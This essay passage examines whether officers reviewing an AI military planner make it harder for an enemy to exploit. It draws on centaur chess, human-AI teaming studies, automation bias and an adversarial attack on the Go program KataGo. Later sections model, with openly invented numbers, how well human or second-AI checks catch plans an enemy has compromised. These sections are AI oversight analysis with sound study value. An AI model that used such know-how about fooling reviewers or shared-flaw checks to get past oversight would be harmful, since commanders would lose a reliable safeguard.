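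Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on one odd game could be an isolated lapse, since the older model also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games but did far worse overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by less than on ARC-AGI-3. Still, gains on one game can fail to carry over to another. The Decoder had reported in March that a model with a hand-built set of tools scored 97.1% on a game its builders knew and 0% on one they didn't.

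Militaries could similarly train planners on thousands of invented wars with peculiar rules. Going by the Witness results, such a planner would probably get better at handling novelty in general, and much better at handling the kinds its trainers had thought of. An enemy would look for kinds they hadn't thought of, and would have less to find than six months earlier if the military used a recent model. A planner built on the best model of March 2026 and still awaiting approval in September would lack nearly all of this progress.

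### What novelty costs the side that uses it

When an army adopts an unfamiliar method, its officers can no longer rely on some of what they know from long practice, such as how long an attack takes and what usually goes wrong. They can regain that knowledge by rehearsing, but the more people rehearse, the more likely the enemy is to find out. Egypt could practise its canal crossing openly before the 1973 war because the new element was Sadat's aim. It couldn't have done so if the crossing technique itself had needed to surprise Israel.

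The attacker's own AI planner is also untrained for the new method. Its developers know how the method works, so they can add it to their simulator, but they have to guess how the enemy will react. If they train the planner on the method, they store part of the secret in the planner's weights, where a spy could steal it. If they don't, the planner may rate the method poorly because it has no example of the method succeeding. A government that fully deferred to such a planner might never use the method, even if it would be the most effective surprise available.

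Surprise also wears off, at a rate that depends on how quickly the defender adapts. Suppose a new method takes the attacker 5 units of effort to prepare and gains him the equivalent of 4 units in its first week. If the defender adapts enough to halve the gain each week, the gains total 8 and the attacker ends up 3 ahead. If the defender has a complete answer after one week, the attacker ends up 1 behind and would have done better with ordinary methods. Against a planner that can't learn during the war and nobody overrules, he gains 4 every week until someone updates it. Rapid learning therefore protects a planner even if the first surprise always succeeds, although an enemy who knows the planner is learning can stage events to teach it the wrong lesson.

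The British faced this problem with Window, strips of metal foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Window was ready in 1942, but Britain held it back for more than a year, largely for fear that the Germans would copy it. The Germans had discovered the same trick and held it back for the same reason. When the British first used it, over Hamburg in July 1943, they lost only 12 of 791 bombers, a far smaller share than usual. Within weeks the Germans were sending up more fighters whose pilots looked for bombers by eye in the light of searchlights and fires, and they later fitted other fighters with radar that the foil did not affect. In March 1944 the British lost 95 bombers in one raid on Nuremberg, though moonlight and a long straight route also contributed.

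German radar operators knew on the first night that something was wrong because their screens were full of echoes. A less obvious surprise, such as an army stopping after ten kilometres when everyone expects it to continue, might give a planner no sign that it has anything to learn.

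## Whether keeping human judgment makes a command harder to exploit

If an army halts after ten kilometres when everyone expected it to go on, an officer reading the AI planner's next order might notice that it ignores the halt, or he might assume that the planner has allowed for it and sign the order. Keeping human judgment helps only if officers catch enough bad plans to make up for the good ones they delay or spoil. Chess has the longest record of people working alongside machines that play better than they do.

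### Centaur chess

In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in 1985. He won every game, but he was in trouble in one until he tricked the computer with a sacrifice it should have refused. A competent human partner might have stopped the computer from accepting it.

Kasparov later paired human players with chess programs, a partnership that chess players call a centaur. In 1998 he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each man using a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the programs cancelled his advantage in calculation by catching both players' tactical blunders. Six games is a small sample, but the computer seems to have made Topalov much harder to exploit. The match could not show whether Topalov's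 judgment also made the computer harder to exploit.

The website Playchess.com ran a "freestyle" tournament in 2005 in which players could use any help they liked, and several grandmasters entered with powerful computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs rated 1685 and 1398, who used three computers and four chess programs. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and his strong colleague 2.5 to 1.5. Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher, a gap at which the weaker player should score about one point in 300 games of ordinary chess.

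Kasparov credits the amateurs' skill at getting their programs to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine if the weak player had a better way of using it. In the same tournament, a strong player with a fairly weak laptop beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Yet machines were already stronger than people playing without help. That November, in a match described in ChessBase's *Throwback Thursday*, computers beat three former world champions 8–4.

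University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared all eight tournaments in the freestyle series, which ran from 2005 to 2008, with games that computers played alone in the same years. The study used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's choices, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'. People may have improved many moves and spoiled a few, though the study didn't test that explanation.

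Kasparov said in a 2017 interview that he still thought a person with several programs was better than the strongest program alone, depending on the operator's skill (chess24, 2017). Results from correspondence chess, where players have 50 days for every ten moves and may use any program, suggest that the difference was already shrinking. ICCF's official results for the *World Championship 24 Final*, which began in 2009, list 101 draws in 136 games, or 74%. ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015) put the share of draws in top tournaments at 80 to 90%. Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) put it at around 98% in many tournaments.

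In the correspondence chess world championship final of 2020 to 2022, 119 of 136 games were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a chess forum post. Excluding that player's games, 97% were draws. Jon Edwards won the title with 14 draws and two wins, one of which came from a clerical error. Ten players shared first place in the next final.

*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how human players lost their influence on the results. In an earlier game, Edwards had found a rook move that a specialist book had missed, leading to a winning endgame too far ahead for the programs of the time to see. Such chances became rare once programs began to evaluate positions with neural networks. In the championship final, Edwards chose an opening that his opponent Sergey Osipov had previously handled inaccurately, and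 manoeuvred for 37 moves to make him push one pawn. Finishing the plan would have taken more than 50 further moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else, but the game still ended in a draw, even though he had studied Osipov's habits and had months to exploit them.

In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) calls it a fantasy that anyone could draw with correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop, and attributes the draws to a "mammoth investment in human time". He describes a program that rated a strong sacrifice correctly only after he made it analyse the moves that followed.

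The draw rates can't show whether the human partner helps, because both sides in every game are centaurs, each a person working with a program. Games would end in draws whether the human partners were equally helpful or equally useless. A better test would pit the same centaurs against programs running alone, at the same slow pace. But the rates do show that a skilled person can now rarely add enough to beat another centaur.

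### What chess leaves out

Hidden information alone doesn't guarantee that human judgment will be useful. Kasparov calls chess a "100 percent information game", since both players can always see everything. Poker players have to cope with hidden cards and bluffing, but programs have since beaten professionals at poker too.

Human judgment might make a command harder to exploit when an enemy feeds it false information. Whether the reported situation is real may be the most useful question an officer at headquarters can ask, and he can sometimes answer it by calling a unit or sending a patrol. The human in a centaur, a team of a person and a chess engine, never has to ask this because the board always shows the true position, so chess results don't measure how well people do this job. People also introduce errors of their own, such as the clerical error in Edwards's championship.

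The rules of chess don't change during a game, so a program's training stays relevant until the last move. In war, a new weapon can make both the planner's training and the officers' experience out of date. People used to be clearly better than AI at working out unfamiliar rules, but the latest models' results on ARC-AGI-3 make it uncertain whether officers would still adapt first.

Correspondence players also have more time, an average of five days for each move, whereas Kasparov and Topalov found it hard to consult their computers in León because their clocks were running. A commander who uses a planner for speed will be closer to Kasparov and Topalov's position, with little time to add anything useful.

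### People and AI in experiments

The broadest evidence on such partnerships comes from outside chess. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations.

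Results varied widely around the average. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Combining the two tended to help where people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt where they were worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) sums this up as "poor performers make poor supervisors". Someone who can't recognise a fake review is also unlikely to know when the AI has misjudged one.

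MIT Sloan (2024) reported that human-AI combinations often fell short on decisions but showed promise in creative work. If the same holds for military planning, officers would do better to draft a plan with the AI than to approve or reject one it has finished.

But these experiments measured performance on ordinary cases, with no enemy choosing the ones the AI would get wrong. Human judgment could help most with plans an enemy has manipulated, but an officer doesn't know which plans those are, so if he defers because the planner is usually right, he will defer to the manipulated plans too.

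Automation bias, or excessive trust in automated systems, can persist even when other evidence contradicts the machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that putting a person in front of a machine therefore creates "a false sense of security". Kahn also notes that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick during F/A-18 catapult launches from carriers, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and their corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch. But engineers understand the physics of a catapult launch well and no enemy is feeding the computer misleading information, whereas a campaign planner has neither advantage.

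Language models may make the bias stronger. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that fluent answers lead people to believe, wrongly, that these systems care about truth and can reflect. They are writing about decisions to go to war, and expect this false confidence to make officials defer more, even where the officials formally make the choice.

Some recent evidence supports this worry. Defense One reports that Wharton researchers found in January 2026 that people using language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour made users more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. A former senior military official told Defense One that, in the rush to deploy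 these models, the Pentagon may not have set up ways to track their effects on users.

Soldiers might behave differently from the people in such studies, because militaries can train and test their staff more thoroughly than most employers. No one appears to have published an experiment in which officers reviewed an AI's campaign plans, some of them rigged by an opponent. The brigade staff at Fort Polk caught many errors, but nobody had designed those errors to escape notice.

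### Reviewing plans for rare blunders

A human reviewer can be useful without planning better than the AI. He may only need to recognise a disastrous plan, as an amateur Go player can see a threatened ring of stones that KataGo misses. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how often such plans appear and how many good plans he stops by mistake.

Suppose that carrying out a compromised plan, one that the enemy has caused to go wrong, does 100 units of damage. Reviewers catch 30% of these plans in time to prevent the damage. They also wrongly stop 10% of sound plans, which does 10 units of damage each time. Review then prevents an average of 30 units of damage per compromised plan and causes an average of 1 unit per sound plan.

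| Share of plans compromised | Saved per plan | Lost per plan | Net result per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2% | 0.60 | 0.98 | −0.38 |
| 5% | 1.50 | 0.95 | +0.55 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 0.90 | +2.10 |

Review breaks even when about 3.2% of plans are compromised. These numbers are invented, and small changes can reverse the result. If reviewers wrongly stopped only 5% of sound plans, review would gain 0.11 per plan even if only 2% were compromised. Under the original assumptions, if review also delayed every plan, at an average loss of 0.6, it would lose 0.05 per plan with 5% compromised.

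The first row describes peacetime, when an enemy is saving his best tricks. Review then has drawbacks and no visible benefit, so an efficiency study would recommend dropping it. Its record would look poor even in wartime. If 5% of plans were compromised, reviewers would stop 1.5 compromised plans and 9.5 sound ones out of every 100 plans. A commander who looked into their objections would find that about six in seven were mistaken, and might press his staff to object less. Under that pressure, the staff could start accepting plans by default instead of truly reviewing them, even if the rules stayed the same.

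However, the table leaves out a large benefit of review, which is that catching one compromised plan may reveal the flaw that produced it. Suppose an enemy can exploit the same flaw ten times before the planner's next update, for a total loss of 1,000 without review. If reviewers have an independent 30% chance of catching each compromised plan and switch the planner off after the first catch, about 2.3 such plans get through on average, and the average loss falls to about 227. That figure excludes any losses from working without the planner. But reviewers who miss the flaw once may keep missing it. If those who miss it the first time always miss it, the average loss falls only to 700.

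Reviewers also give the enemy another target, and the experts Kunertova consulted judged people to be the most vulnerable part of military AI. An enemy could use forged reports or bribery to make officers distrust good plans. If the officers then stopped 40% of sound plans instead of 10%, review would lose 2.3 per plan with 5% of plans compromised. The military would then be harder to exploit without the officers.

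A military could measure how well its reviewers catch flawed plans by planting some in exercises. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags to keep screeners alert. Planting flawed plans would also ensure that officers who objected were sometimes right, giving them less reason to stop objecting. Chinese exercises in overruling bad advice from a machine have a similar aim. But testers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, so a high score could still overstate how many of a real enemy's tricks the officers would catch.

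### What reviewers are able to see

Even alert officers can't catch a compromised plan that looks exactly like a sound one, as it probably will if they see only the planner's own summary. The summary comes from the same information and reasoning as the plan, so if the plan relies on a forged report, the summary will present the forgery as fact. KataGo's estimates showed it winning until late in the games it lost to the ring attack. A reviewer who read only those estimates would have had no reason to object, but one who looked at the board could have seen the ring closing.

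In the example, officers who couldn't tell compromised plans from the rest might still stop 10% of each. With 5% of plans compromised, their review would save 0.5 per plan and lose 0.95, a net loss of 0.45. They would do better to approve everything, for a net result of zero. The benefit of review therefore depends on giving officers information that the planner hasn't already filtered.

A planner may read far more reports than a staff could, so officers may be unable to review all the originals. They could instead pick the few claims that would make the plan disastrous if false, and check those at the source. Before sending the last reserve north, for example, they might ask whether anyone has seen the enemy division there or only heard its radio. Officers should choose these claims themselves, because a planner that hasn't detected a forgery may not flag it for checking.

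Officers could also write a short estimate of their own before reading the planner's. They could then examine the points where the two disagree, and they would keep some practice in making assessments without help. But this takes time, and their estimate may be wrong more often than the planner's. Writing a separate estimate would be most useful for a few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as committing a reserve, and least useful for routine orders.

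### A second AI as the check

A military could have another AI check the planner's work. The amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament used four programs, which gave them several evaluations of the same position. A second AI could examine a plan in minutes, without the fatigue or career concerns that can affect a human reviewer.

Suppose a second AI catches 80% of compromised plans and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and the command drops every plan it flags. With 2% of plans compromised, this check gains 1.11 per plan, while human review loses 0.38. If the second AI and the planner come from the same base model, and whatever misleads one misleads the other 90% of the time, the second AI catches only 10% of compromised plans and the check loses 0.29 per plan. The check's value therefore depends mostly on the second AI failing in different situations from the planner.

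Evidence from Go suggests that separately developed programs offer some protection, but less than this calculation might imply. The adversary trained to beat KataGo rarely beat Leela Zero, so a check by Leela Zero might have exposed some of KataGo's mistakes. But a person beat both programs with the same strategy, and Leela Zero might have approved the moves that led KataGo into the trap. An enemy who knew a command used two systems could also look for a trick that worked on both.

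Buying AI planners from two suppliers doesn't guarantee that the planners will have different flaws. Both suppliers may have started from the same published model or trained on much of the same web text, and one may have trained its model on the other's answers. A military could estimate the overlap by attacking each system and counting how many successful attacks also work on the other. This would be more informative than comparing their scores in exercises, since two good planners will agree on many ordinary decisions whether or not they share a hidden flaw.

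The second AI might do better to play the enemy, looking for the reply that would most damage the first plan, than to write its own plan. Many situations have several reasonable answers, so two systems writing separate plans would often disagree, and the command would have to investigate constantly. Playing the enemy would expose a plan that left the army open to disaster, though it might miss one that was merely too cautious.

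Adding officers to this arrangement would not necessarily improve it. In the example with an independent second AI, about a quarter of the flagged plans are compromised, so carrying out a flagged plan would mean an average loss of about 25, while dropping a sound one would mean a loss of only 10. If officers reviewed the flagged plans and wrongly stopped 10% of the sound ones, they would have to stop more than 72% of the compromised ones to do better than a rule that automatically dropped every flagged plan. If they stopped only their usual 30% of compromised plans, the gain per plan would fall from 1.11 to 0.43.

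A command that followed the automatic rule would still defer fully, but to two systems instead of one. It would have a check without human review, which weakens the argument that a military has to keep human judgment to protect itself from rare blunders. The case for human review would be stronger if officers could get information that neither AI had.

If the AI planner and a second AI both read the same forged message about a division in the north, they may both accept it, even if separate teams built them from different data. The military could give the second AI its own sensors, but both systems may still lack some facts. An officer who can telephone the brigade facing that division may then be more useful than a third AI, provided the order can wait for the call.
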